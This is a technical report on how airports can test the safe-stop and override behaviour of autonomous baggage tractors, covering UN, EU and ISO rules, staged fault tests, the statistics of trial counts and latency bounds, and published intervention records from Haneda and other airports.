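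Testers can stage an exit from the design domain by moving the domain's boundary on the vehicle's map so that it crosses the track. They can also use water sprayers to create weather the vehicle isn't designed for. Under Regulation 157, if the point where the system must stop driving is known in advance, the system must request a takeover early enough for the vehicle to come to rest before that point even if nobody responds. A tractor travelling at 15 km/h that gave its driver ten seconds to respond would have to issue the request at least 45 metres before that point, or 53 metres with the loaded train, excluding brake delay.

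In the test of an unanswered takeover request, the safety driver does nothing. In useful variations, the driver leaves the seat or responds only after the minimal risk manoeuvre has started.

The testers press every stop button, including the remote ones, while the tractor is driving and again during a minimal risk manoeuvre. They repeat the test with the main computer switched off. Releasing a button must not start the tractor.

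These faults are only a sample. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including flash ice, landslides and passengers who interfere with the controls. Faults also occur together. Regulation 157 requires the authority to check the response to a fault in at least one unit, but not the response when several units fail at once. On a tractor, one blown fuse might disable both the radio and the computer, so it makes sense to pull fuses as well as disconnect single parts.

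### Measuring where the train ends up

Testers can measure the stopping distance with a tape from the painted line to the tractor's front, so that no software error can affect the result. To track the tractor before it stops, they can use a satellite receiver corrected by a nearby ground station, which is typically accurate to about two centimetres under an open sky. Wheel-speed sensors are less reliable for distance, because a locked wheel stops turning while the vehicle is still sliding.

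The testers also need the position of every dolly. Dollies cut corners and can swing out of line under braking, so the tractor may be in its lane when the last dolly isn't. Testers can define the permitted path as the ISO draft for low-speed vehicles does, by treating the route as a line without width and surrounding it with a "drivable area" whose width may vary along it.

Two light beams a known distance apart measure the speed at the start. Even a small error matters, because if the loaded train enters at 15.6 km/h instead of 15, its braking distance grows by 8%, or 0.9 metres.

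Cameras should run until someone has released the vehicle. A May 2026 amendment to a UN technical regulation on automated driving, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That window would cover the loaded train's stop from 15 km/h, which takes about 6.5 seconds, but not a slow roll or an unauthorised restart minutes later.

### What the road rules require

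Regulation 157 is the most detailed of the open texts on overrides. A driver can override the steering with an input that exceeds a set force and duration, and can override the speed control by braking harder than the system. To switch the system off with a button, the driver must press it deliberately, for example twice in a row, and must have control of the steering while doing so. The approval tests must include driver overrides.

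The regulation also permits the system to reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This rule is reasonable on a motorway, where a knocked steering wheel could send a car into the next lane, but it would be a poor one for a stop button, because the person pressing it may have seen an aircraft's tail that the sensors missed.

If the driver doesn't answer a takeover request, the system must intensify the warning within four seconds. Unless there is a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre. A tractor that followed this rule at a constant 25 km/h would travel 69 metres before it began to brake. The ten seconds give an inattentive car driver time to resume driving, which is unnecessary when a safety driver is already watching or the cab is empty.

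During the manoeuvre, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². This is an upper limit, so the loaded baggage train would satisfy it at 0.77 m/s², even though it would take five times as far to stop as it would at 4 m/s². The track tests use one load, agreed between the manufacturer and the authority, and the manufacturer uses documents to show that the system works at all other loads. Documents are a weak substitute for a second set of runs when a vehicle's deceleration may fall by two-thirds after it picks up a train.

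The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, use the same 4 m/s² limit and require the vehicle to stop "in the safest possible place". Where no specific traffic rules apply, they limit horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² in normal driving with standing passengers. An apron bus braking at that rate from 25 km/h would need 10 metres to stop. Passengers must also have a way to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which would suit an apron bus or a crew shuttle.

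The valet parking rules of March 2026 cover vehicles that move at speeds closer to an airport tractor's. Their tests include an override from outside the vehicle and staged faults, both in the vehicle and in the external equipment that guides it. Testing faults in the external equipment matters wherever a tractor relies on fixed cameras. But the rules set no stopping time or distance for these tests, and they leave the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority.

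### The UN rules adopted in 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, Regulation 185, had not yet been adopted in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months.

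The drafts offer little help to airports looking for a pass mark. Japan's representative explained that they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its use. This approach suits a manufacturer with a large fleet and a lot of data, but an airport with six tractors still needs limits it can check on a track.

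GlobalAutoRegs lists a plan for at least two more rounds of amendments to the rules. A separate proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would require the vehicle to stop when too little time remains for a person to take over.

### Low-speed vehicles and industrial trucks

The ISO draft mentioned above became ISO 22737, which applies to Level 4 vehicles on set routes at up to 32 km/h. Of these standards, it best fits an airport tractor's driving task. The draft has sections on emergency stops and deceleration, and a minimal risk manoeuvre test with its own trigger and pass criteria. It defines day as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux. A floodlit apron falls between the two, so an airport should test in its own lighting.

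ISO 23793-1 distinguishes two simple manoeuvres: a straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the lane, and an in-lane stop, in which it follows the lane as it brakes. A draft second part adds stops on the road shoulder. On a bend, straight and in-lane stops end in very different places. If the loaded train needs 15.6 metres to stop and its wheels straighten at the start of a bend with a 30-metre radius, the tractor ends up nearly four metres outside its intended path. An airport that accepts a straight stop as a fallback should therefore test it on the tightest bend of the route.

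ISO 3691-4, which covers driverless industrial trucks in factories and warehouses, uses two cylinders to test whether a truck detects people. One is 200 millimetres across and 600 long and lies on the floor like a fallen person. The other is 70 millimetres across and stands 400 high like a lower leg. These are sensible obstacles for a baggage hall, but neither resembles an aircraft's tail, so a tractor could pass both tests and still fail to detect the hazard in the pushback example.

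The rules also disagree on who may end a stop.

| Rules | Who or what allows the vehicle to move again |
|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver, by manual input |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | The system's self-checks, an operator, or both, once the cause has gone |
| EU rules for valet parking | A driver, in manual mode |
| ISO 23793-1, as described by Kröger and Brettin | Always a person |

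Requiring a person to approve the restart seems right for an airport, at least at first. A self-check can confirm that the link is back, but a loader may have stepped between the dollies while the train was stopped.

### Cutting the power or braking first

Machinery engineers sort stops into three categories, defined in the standard IEC 60204-1.

| Category | What happens | Effect on an electric tractor |
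|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the drive goes off at once | Brakes that springs hold on will grip, but braking by the motor is lost |
| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then the power goes off | The tractor can brake smoothly and can't drive off afterwards |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and the power stays on | The tractor can restart quickly, but software may be all that keeps it still |

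An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits ordinary halts, such as waiting for a bus to pass.

For most airport vehicles, category 1 looks better because the braking can build up gradually, which is easier on loads, standing passengers and an aircraft's nose gear. But category 1 needs a timer that cuts the power even if the controlled braking fails, and the delay it needs depends on the load. The loaded train takes 5.4 seconds to brake from 15 km/h. If the timer cuts the power after three seconds, the train is still moving at almost 7 km/h, and only brakes that work without power can finish the stop.

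The emergency stop should not depend on the driving software, because the software is often the reason someone presses it. If the button is only an input to the main computer, it won't work when that computer freezes. Engineers usually wire the button to a separate safety circuit that applies the brakes and cuts the drive. The circuit carries current during normal operation, so a broken wire stops the vehicle just as pressing the button does.

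The radio receiver for a remote stop should feed the same safety circuit, and losing the radio signal should have the same effect as pressing the button. An independent circuit has no information about where the vehicle is, so it may stop it in a bad place. A fixed braking profile in the circuit can at least avoid an unnecessarily violent stop.

### Stopping in place or moving clear

Stopping in place needs the least from a damaged vehicle, because a straight stop needs only brakes. The stopping distance is also predictable. Moving a faulty vehicle adds risks. Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator might lose the connection partway, the vehicle might swerve into a worse position, and drivers who are used to a stationary vehicle may not expect it to move.

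The objection is that a stationary vehicle is itself a hazard. The UK government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) described a car stopped in its lane as a risk to vehicles approaching from behind, and treated the minimal risk manoeuvre as a last resort. Regulation 157 reflects the same concern by requiring systems that drive faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre.

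Braking suddenly is dangerous too. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked to a halt with a human driver close behind. They took about 186,000 starting situations from recorded traffic on a straight urban road and found high collision rates for any substantial immediate braking. The driver behind has no warning because the lost connection isn't visible from outside the car. The simulation shows that such collisions are plausible, but Brettin and colleagues did not intend it to estimate how often they would happen on real roads.

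The same problem can arise on a service road. Suppose a tractor without trailers brakes from 15 km/h at 2.5 m/s² while a loaded train follows at the same speed. If the train's driver takes 1.5 seconds to brake, the train needs a gap of 14 metres to avoid a collision. If the tractor slows at 0.77 m/s² instead, a gap of just over 6 metres is enough, but the tractor's own braking distance grows from 3.5 to 11.3 metres. Gentle braking is therefore better when the tractor loses its link on a clear road, but it needs to brake hard for an obstacle ahead.

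A 15-metre train that has just reached a 20-metre crossing has to travel 35 metres before its last dolly is clear of it. At 5 km/h, that takes 25 seconds.

Stopping in place seems the better default for an airport tractor, except when a fault leaves it able to drive. A tractor that has lost only its link still has working sensors, steering and brakes, so it could reasonably continue at low speed to a marked lay-by nearby. One that has lost its position or its main computer should stop at once. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a vehicle should perhaps not drive at all where its minimal risk manoeuvre would end in an unacceptable place. If a route can't avoid such a place, for example a taxiway crossing, the tractor can check its link, its brakes and the space on the far side before it enters, and then keep going unless something is in its way.

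### A test sheet

An airport can run every test in two set-ups, one ordinary and one close to the worst it permits.

| Setting | Ordinary | Hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 km/h | Highest permitted speed |
| Load | Half-loaded train | Heaviest permitted train |
| Surface | Dry and level | Wet, on the steepest descent of the route |
| Light | Daylight | Night, with apron floodlights |

Airports that operate in snow need a third set-up. The first runs should be at walking pace, so that a gross failure does no damage.

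| Test | How to stage it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Link lost | Disconnect the antenna, then block each direction separately | Driving off when the link returns |
| Link slow | Delay every message by four seconds | Old messages restarting the heartbeat timer |
| Sensor blind | Cover it, unplug it, then freeze its data | Driving on with a frozen picture |
| Computer dead | Cut its power, then freeze its software | Brakes that wait for a command |
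| Position wrong | Insert a jump, then a slow drift | Dollies outside the lane |
| Design domain exceeded | Move the boundary on the map | Stopping after the boundary instead of before it |
| Takeover request unanswered | Driver does nothing, then leaves the seat | Warnings that stop too early |
| Stop button pressed | Press each one, with the computer on and off | Movement when someone releases the button |
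| No fault | Drive the route normally | Needless stops |

Running each test five times in each set-up takes 90 runs if every test has only one version, and considerably more with the variations. At 15 minutes a run, 90 runs take about 22 hours on the track. This many runs is enough to expose gross faults, but proving a high success rate takes far more. After a change to the software or the brakes, the airport should repeat at least the tests that the change could affect.

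| Group | Fields to record for every run |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Software version, total mass, number of dollies, tyre pressure, brake temperature |
| Conditions | Surface, slope, weather, light |
| Fault | Type, start time, proof that it took hold, end time |
| Timing | Detection, brake request, first deceleration, standstill, alert |
| Movement | Speed at the trigger, highest deceleration, stopping distance, greatest departure from the path |
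| Final position | Tractor and every dolly, distance to the nearest keep-clear area, any shifted load |
| After the stop | Any movement, who received the alert, who released the vehicle and how |
| Result | Pass or fail for each of the seven conditions, or void with the reason |

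## Statistics: what a number of successful trials proves

Suppose a baggage train passes the link-loss test five times out of five. A train that stops correctly only 55% of the time would still pass all five runs about once in 20 attempts, so five successes can't rule out a success rate that low. An airport can use the same calculation to find how many trials it needs for any success rate it wants to claim.

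### When every trial succeeds

Treat each demand as a trial that succeeds or fails, and assume that every trial has the same chance of success, *p*, whatever happened in the others. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then *pⁿ*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the lowest success rate that is still plausible after a clean record:

**lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)**

This bound has 95% confidence, which means that if testers used the formula on many vehicles, it would overstate the true success rate at most 5% of the time. The probability that one particular vehicle's success rate is above its bound also depends on how good the vehicle was likely to be before testing, so it may not be 95%.

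Three passes out of three show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate exceeds about 37%. Some test phases in *Guidance on the Use of Autonomous Vehicles at the Airside* (2025), from Singapore's civil aviation authority, CAAS, require a vehicle to meet each requirement at least three times. That is a reasonable way to catch gross faults, but it provides almost no evidence of reliability.

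To find the number of clean trials for a chosen success rate, turn the formula round:

**n = ln 0.05 / ln p**

Rounded up, this gives 59 trials for 95%, 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. At 15 minutes a trial, 299 trials take about 75 hours on the track and 2,995 take about 750. As a quick estimate, the highest plausible failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is about 3/*n*.

### When some trials fail

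The exact binomial interval extends this reasoning to sets of trials that include failures. Its lower end is the success rate that would produce a result at least as good as the observed one 5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate that would produce a result at least as bad 5% of the time.

In the earlier track-test example, all ten runs met three basic conditions, but only seven met the full list. Ten successes out of ten give a lower bound of 74% on the success rate. Seven out of ten give an interval from 39% to 91%, which is too wide to be very useful for planning.

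Many statistics programs allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end of the interval instead of 5%. The interval for seven successes in ten trials then runs from 35% to 93%, and the lower bound for 59 trials without a failure is 93.9% instead of 95%. A test report needs to give the convention as well as the result.

The table shows how many trials it takes to claim each success rate with 95% confidence.

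| Success rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Before they start, testers have to choose how many failures the test will allow. Suppose they plan 59 runs with no failures but, if one occurs, extend the test to 93 runs and pass the vehicle if there are no more. A vehicle with a true success rate of exactly 95% would then pass 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, make the same point about road tests that allow no hazardous events. If one happens, the test has failed, and driving further to offset it raises the chance of approving a bad system.

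### Bounds on latency

A control room can have a lower mean latency than another and still be more dangerous. Suppose every override from one room takes 3 seconds, while overrides from a second room take 2.5 seconds in 95 cases out of 100 and 8 seconds in the other five. The second room has the lower mean, at about 2.8 seconds. But in the pushback example, where the tractor had to start braking within 5.2 seconds, the second room would fail one time in 20 and the first would never fail.

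A 99th percentile latency of 5.2 seconds means that 99% of overrides take effect within 5.2 seconds. If an airport has already set a time limit, it can count each override that takes effect within the limit as a success and use the table above.

If no time limit has been set, the slowest run can be used to set one. The chance that 299 independent runs all fall below the true 99th percentile is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The slowest of the 299 is therefore an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. *Nonparametric (Distribution-Free) Tolerance Limits*, from the US government laboratory PNNL, gives the same formula for checking whether a building is still contaminated. The method works for any distribution, so it suits takeover times, which have long tails.

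With fewer runs, the slowest one bounds a lower percentile. After 20 runs it covers only the 86th.

If the operator never responds in one of 299 runs, that run counts as the slowest, and the set gives no usable bound. With 473 runs, the second-slowest time can serve as the bound instead. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) describes the general procedure for choosing which ranked measurement to use and notes that bounds of this type tend to be higher for a given sample size. Assuming a lognormal shape would allow fewer runs, but the result would depend on the slow end of the curve, where a small sample has hardly any data.

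Testers should discard a very slow run only if separate evidence, such as a faulty clock, shows that the measurement was wrong.

### Success per demand and incidents per kilometre

A success rate per demand describes how well a vehicle stops when it has to. Incidents per kilometre also depend on how often it has to. Betschinske and colleagues describe a way to separate the two, which for a safe stop becomes:

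**failed stops per km = demands per km × chance of failure per demand**

A tractor that needs a safe stop once every 500 km and succeeds 99% of the time will have one failed stop per 50,000 km on average. If that tractor, with the same brakes and software, drives in a lane behind parked aircraft where it needs a safe stop every 50 km, it will average one failed stop per 5,000 km.

The two measures need different mathematics. As Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain, demands are separate trials, while driving is continuous exposure to a rate of events. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the chance of none in *d* kilometres is e^(−rd). For a confidence level *C*, the highest plausible rate after a clean drive is

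**r = −ln(1 − C) / d**

According to Betschinske and colleagues, the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 uses this formula to calculate how far to drive when validating automatic emergency braking. Rarer events require longer distances. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that autonomous vehicles would have to drive millions or even billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

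### Where Singapore's confidence figures come from

The CAAS circular sets a minimum distance for each test phase and lists incidents per 1,000 km at 50% and 95% confidence. It attributes these figures to "statistical modelling" without giving the model. The calculated columns below are a reconstruction that assumes no incidents over the combined day and night distance.

| Distance | CAAS, 50% | Calculated, ln 2 / d | CAAS, 95% | Calculated, −ln 0.05 / d |
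|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 0.69 | 0.693 | 2.99 | 2.996 |
| 2,500 km | 0.27 | 0.277 | 1.19 | 1.198 |
| 27,500 km | 0.025 | 0.0252 | 0.109 | 0.1089 |
| 5,000 km | 0.138 | 0.1386 | 0.599 | 0.5991 |

*Incidents per 1,000 km, with d in thousands of kilometres.*

All eight figures match, although CAAS seems to have truncated four of them instead of rounding. The confidence figures therefore add nothing to the requirement to drive the minimum distance without an incident. One incident in the first 1,000 km would raise the 95% bound from 2.996 to 4.74.

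Even the longest phase does not rule out a fairly high incident rate. After 27,500 km without an incident, the true rate could still be one incident every 9,200 km. At that rate, an airport with twenty tractors each driving 50 km a day would have an incident about every nine days.

The 50% confidence figures are much weaker evidence. A vehicle with exactly the incident rate given would have an even chance of completing the phase without an incident. Betschinske and colleagues list lowering the confidence requirement as one way to shorten a test, but rate it as a significant threat to the test's validity.

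### Why clean mileage says little about stopping

Suppose a tractor's safe stop doesn't work at all, and the tractor needs one every 20,000 km on average. It would still have a 25% chance of driving 27,500 km without needing a safe stop. Its record would then show no failures, but only because the safe stop was never tested.

A few real demands don't help much either. If five occurred during those 27,500 km and the tractor stopped correctly each time, they would show only that its success rate is at least 55%. CAAS also requires tests with staged failures, which ordinary driving can't replace.

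Its circular also counts cycles of some tasks, such as loading cargo containers. Each cycle is a demand, so 5,000 cycles without a failure would show a success rate of at least 99.94% per cycle. But docking with a cargo loader is a different task from stopping after a lost link, so the success rate for one doesn't establish the rate for the other.

Combining staged trials with mileage reduces the driving needed to put a limit on the rate of failed stops. Suppose a tractor makes 299 staged stops without a failure, which shows with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 1% of demands for a stop. It also drives 27,500 km and meets five demands, so the true frequency of demands is at most 0.38 per 1,000 km, also with 95% confidence. Multiplying the two limits gives at most one failed stop per 260,000 km, with at least 90% confidence because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong. Showing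 the same thing by driving alone would take about 600,000 km without a failed stop.

This calculation works only if the staged demands are as hard as the real ones. If the testers always cut the link on a straight, dry road, the 1% doesn't apply to a wet bend.

### When trials are not independent

If testers cut the link 299 times in one afternoon, with the same train on the same stretch of track, the later runs add very little evidence, because whatever made the first run succeed is still present.

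A rough rule from survey sampling shows the loss. If testers run each set-up *m* times and the results within a set-up have a correlation of *ρ*, then

**effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)**

If 60 set-ups are run five times each, and runs of the same set-up have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones. If every run succeeds, they show a success rate of at least 97%, instead of the 99% that 300 independent runs would show. It is better to run 300 different combinations of speed, load, surface and position once each. Likewise, an airport learns less from 15 responses from each of 20 safety drivers than from one response from each of 300.

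Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that more failure-free tests can lower confidence in software. In one example, an assessor starts out 75% confident that the software fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim no more than one failure in 10,000. If the assessor even slightly suspects that the tests are positively correlated, confidence in that claim rises with the first failure-free tests but eventually falls as more accumulate. A very long failure-free record could mean that the tests are too easy or that the testers are missing failures.

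This is a worst-case calculation, and an airport with a few hundred runs doesn't need to worry about having too many successes. The fall disappears if the calculation allows some chance that the software has no faults. Salako and Zhao don't expect autonomous driving software to be free of faults, though a very simple stop circuit could be.

### When the vehicle or the scenarios change

The formulas assume a constant chance of success, which a software update can change. If a developer tests ten versions with 30 clean runs each, only 30 of the 300 runs count for the current version, and they show a success rate of at least about 90%. The count has to restart after any change that could affect the stop, including a repair made because a trial failed. Singapore's circular doesn't require developers to repeat the initial test phase after adjusting deceleration settings. This exemption looks too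 generous for safe stops, because changing the deceleration changes every stopping distance.

Testers also choose the scenarios, usually to find faults, which leaves the success rate in service unknown. Zhao and colleagues point out that covering every category of scenario doesn't reveal how often the vehicle will fail in operation. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the software faults were so rare that each would appear only once in 5,000 years of use. A test team could fix dozens of those faults and barely improve safety.

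Neither staged scenarios nor ordinary driving is always better at finding the faults that matter. In one case that Zhao and colleagues analyze, a fault appears in only one type of scenario, and the better method is whichever one includes that type more often. Computer failures on a taxiway crossing are surely rare enough in ordinary driving to be worth staging.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by missing a danger or by intervening without need. They found that a log that doesn't distinguish these failures can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. A tractor's missed stops and needless stops therefore need separate counts. Needless stops are hard to identify afterwards, because a safe outcome after braking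 doesn't prove that the tractor had to brake.

### Ways to get by with fewer trials

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the road testing of driver assistance and automated driving systems. They found that all ten had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road tests, though several could still help an airport.

If a tractor has two independent ways to stop, and each passes 59 trials without a failure when tested separately, testers can be at least 90% confident that each fails at most 5% of the time and that both fail together in at most 0.25% of demands. Showing the same limit of 0.25% by testing the whole tractor would take 920 trials without a failure, instead of 118. However, real backups often share parts. A heartbeat timer and an emergency stop button may both rely on the same brakes, so worn brakes would defeat both. Testers therefore need to know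 the design in detail before they can multiply the failure rates.

**Stratified scenarios.** Testers can divide demands into groups, measure the failure rate in each group and weight it by the group's share of real demands:

**overall failure rate = Σ (share of demands × failure rate in that group)**

Suppose lost links make up 80% of demands, blocked lanes 15% and computer failures 5%, with measured failure rates of 1%, 2% and 20%. Weighted by these shares, the overall failure rate is 2.1%, while a simple average of the three rates would be 7.7%.

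The shares are hard to know before the service starts, and Zhao and colleagues warn that they can change with new roads or roadworks. An acceptable average can also hide a group with very poor results, such as the computer failures here. An airport should therefore set a limit for each group as well as for the total, although the number of trials grows quickly when each group needs 59 without a failure.

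In sequential testing, testers update a score after each trial and stop when it reaches a pass or fail line, rather than fixing the number of trials in advance. Suppose they want to distinguish a vehicle that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 1% of the time, with a 5% chance of passing the worse vehicle and a 10% chance of failing the better one. Under a common version of the method, a vehicle passes after 71 trials with no failures or 111 trials with one. It fails the test if it has two failures in the first 25 trials.

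That is more than the 59 trials without a failure that a fixed test requires, but testers can continue after a failure without invalidating the statistics, and they can reject a poor vehicle early. Betschinske and colleagues consider the method ready to use, with moderate threats to validity. However, the method doesn't make repeated runs independent. The count must also restart if the developer repairs the fault, and near aircraft a failed stop usually calls for a repair rather than another 40 trials.

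**Evidence from earlier deployments.** Bayesian statistics combine the results of new trials with a prior, which is what the assessor believed beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests basing the prior on the share of similar systems that turned out to be free of safety faults, with some caution about the data. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior that fits a few stated beliefs and reports the least favourable result.

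*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to a vehicle that moves to a new setting. The assessor starts 80% confident that the vehicle fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000, and 90% confident that the new setting is no worse than the old one. After 200 scenarios without a failure in the new setting, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the vehicle fails there in no more than one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this confidence to 89.9%.

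Those 1,000 old scenarios replace only about 120 new ones, and further old evidence adds less and less. This seems about right for a tractor that moves between airports with different weather, markings and radio coverage. Singapore gives a shorter test to vehicle models that have driven at least 46,000 km at other airports, but its circular doesn't specify how much new testing that distance should replace.

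The main objection to this method is that its result depends heavily on the prior. The assessor in the example was 80% confident of an even stricter claim before seeing any scenarios, and a manufacturer has an incentive to be confident. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work.

Small technical choices can also matter a great deal. In an example by Salako and Muhammad, a monitor fails once after a long run without failures. No number of later successes can restore the lost confidence if the assessor assumes only a minimum overall failure rate, but a finite number is enough if the assessor instead assumes a tiny minimum rate for each type of failure. An airport that accepts a Bayesian argument should ask for the result under several priors and for the plain binomial bound from its own trials.

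## What records from airports and public roads show

Testers know how many demands occurred in a staged trial because they caused them. Real demands in daily service are counted only if somebody notices and records them. Airports and vehicle makers readily publish distances and numbers of trips, but they seldom publish how often a person had to step in, and almost never how quickly the person did so.

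### Eight failed missions at Atlantic City

In spring 2025, the Airfield Autonomy Initiative, an FAA-sponsored programme, ran three kinds of driverless vehicle for eight weeks at Atlantic City International Airport and a pavement research centre next to it. A modified utility vehicle swept up debris, a robotic platform patrolled the perimeter and an electric mower cut the grass. The National Center for Manufacturing Sciences, which handled the contracts, reports 1,763 missions with a success rate of 99.55% and no safety issues.

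Eight is the only number of failures that rounds to that percentage. If the missions were independent trials, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 0.9%, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For safety issues, the upper bound is 0.17% per mission, or one in 590. The vehicles ran a little over 30 missions a day, so at that rate they would have a safety issue about every 19 days.

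These figures pool three very different types of machine. If each type ran a third of the missions and the mower had all eight failures, its failure rate would be 1.4% and the others' would be zero. NCMS also reports two weeks of steady daily operation without a failure. This may not reflect improvement, because eight failures scattered at random over eight weeks would leave a given two-week period free of failures one time in ten.

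The success rate provides very little information about stopping. NCMS says that emergency stops worked reliably on all the vehicles, and that on-site and remote operators could override the vehicles immediately. But it doesn't report how many overrides or emergency stops there were, or the latency of either. It also doesn't define a successful mission. The patrol vehicle halts at an obstacle and waits for instructions, so a mission could have counted as a success even if it needed a person's help several times.

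COAST Autonomous, whose software controlled all three vehicles, reports "zero incidents or violations" in NCMS's *COAST Airfield Autonomy Initiative (AAI)*, a bid for a $50,000 prize. The bid also describes a live event in which one operator commanded robots in Florida, Texas and Michigan, but again gives no latency. An FAA research team has been visiting airports that adopted such vehicles early, including Cincinnati/Northern Kentucky, where it watched an autonomous carrier for cargo containers. Override counts from those airports would be more useful than another mission total.

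### Large distances and few interventions on record

Hong Kong has the longest record. Its fleet has covered more than three million kilometres, according to Airport World's *Efficiency driver* (2026). In *HKIA shows way with autonomous vehicles*, Leung described an earlier total of 2.2 million as "a most impressive and reliable track record". The figures for Urumqi come from 孔. ACI Asia-Pacific's *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous tractors* (2026) gives the number of test trips in Singapore, and Zurich Airport's *Automated shuttle buses now operate without a safety driver on board* (2026) gives the distance at Zürich. The table's figures for Haneda come from slides by Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways.

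| Airport | Vehicles | Activity | Interventions by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | More than 70 | More than 3 million km | Not given |
| Urumqi | More than 70 | More than 1.6 million driverless km | Not given |
| Zürich | 2 shuttles | More than 15,000 km, nearly all with a safety driver | Not given |
| Changi | 2 tractors at first | More than 5,000 test trips before driverless service | Not given |
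| Haneda, All Nippon Airways | 6 tractors | 1,791 runs on a 1.5 km route | 47 |

Haneda's vehicles drove far less, about 2,700 kilometres if every run covered the whole route. But Haneda's is the only row with enough data to calculate an intervention rate, which is one every 57 kilometres. At that rate, Hong Kong's three million kilometres would have involved more than 50,000 interventions. The real number may be far lower, since Hong Kong's operator has had years to clear its routes, but it can't be calculated from the published distance alone.

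The missing figures also affect staffing, because the number of vehicles one person can safely supervise depends on how often each one needs help. At Changi, a remote operator in a control centre can step in immediately, according to Airport World. At Zürich, the former safety drivers now monitor the shuttles from a remote cockpit, and the airport expects one employee to supervise several buses in future.

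### What stopped the tractors at Haneda

All Nippon Airways has published counts from a trial as well as from regular service. In July 2024 it ran one tractor at Haneda for 15 working days with the manufacturer, Toyota Industries. A monitor sat in the driver's seat for the first two days. After that the seat was empty, and a monitor in a vehicle behind could stop the tractor by remote control. All Nippon Airways and Toyota Industries (2024) define and count three kinds of human action in *自動運転トーイングトラクター実証実験計画・結果*.

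| Action | Definition | Times in 166 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Override | The monitor in the driver's seat senses danger and brakes | 3 |
| Emergency stop | The monitor in the following vehicle senses danger and stops the tractor remotely | 2 |
| Manual intervention | Someone boards the stopped tractor and drives it to its destination | 49 |

The counts overlap, because four of the five stops by monitors led to a manual intervention. The other 45 interventions followed automatic stops.

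The monitors stopped the tractor for ordinary reasons. One braked when another vehicle entered a junction without stopping, and again for fear that the tractor's mirror would touch a parked delivery vehicle. A third override came when an oncoming driver flashed his lights to wave a pedestrian across. The two remote stops involved a vehicle that signalled left and then went straight, and a worker standing in the road to guide an aircraft.

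All Nippon Airways and Toyota Industries concluded that the tractor could have continued safely or would have stopped by itself in all five cases. This is plausible for the mirror but less convincing for the worker in the road, because the companies reasoned that the sensors would have detected the red cones on either side of him, and they also want a rule on where workers should place their cones. Replaying the recorded sensor data through the software, with the monitor's action removed, would test such claims better.

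All three overrides happened in the two days when somebody sat at the controls, and only two stops followed in the next thirteen days. The monitors may have relaxed as they got used to the tractor, or perhaps someone in the vehicle behind can't judge how close a mirror is to a parked van. In either case, the number of overrides depends on the monitors as well as the tractor, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean the tractor drove well.

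The 45 automatic stops are a useful sample of real demands to stop. None ended in a collision, which gives a lower bound of about 94% on the chance of stopping without contact. But 19 happened at the entrance to a stand or on the bend just inside it, with the tractor's dollies sticking out into the traffic lane behind. If blocking a lane counts as stopping in an unacceptable place, no more than 26 of the 45 stops (58%) succeeded. The sample also includes only stops for obstacles that the sensors detected.

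Only 70% of the trial runs finished without a manual intervention. For regular service between December 2025 and May 2026, the airline's slides report 47 interventions in 1,791 runs and a completion rate of 97.8%. If each intervention had interrupted a different run, the rate would be 97.4%, so perhaps a few runs needed more than one intervention.

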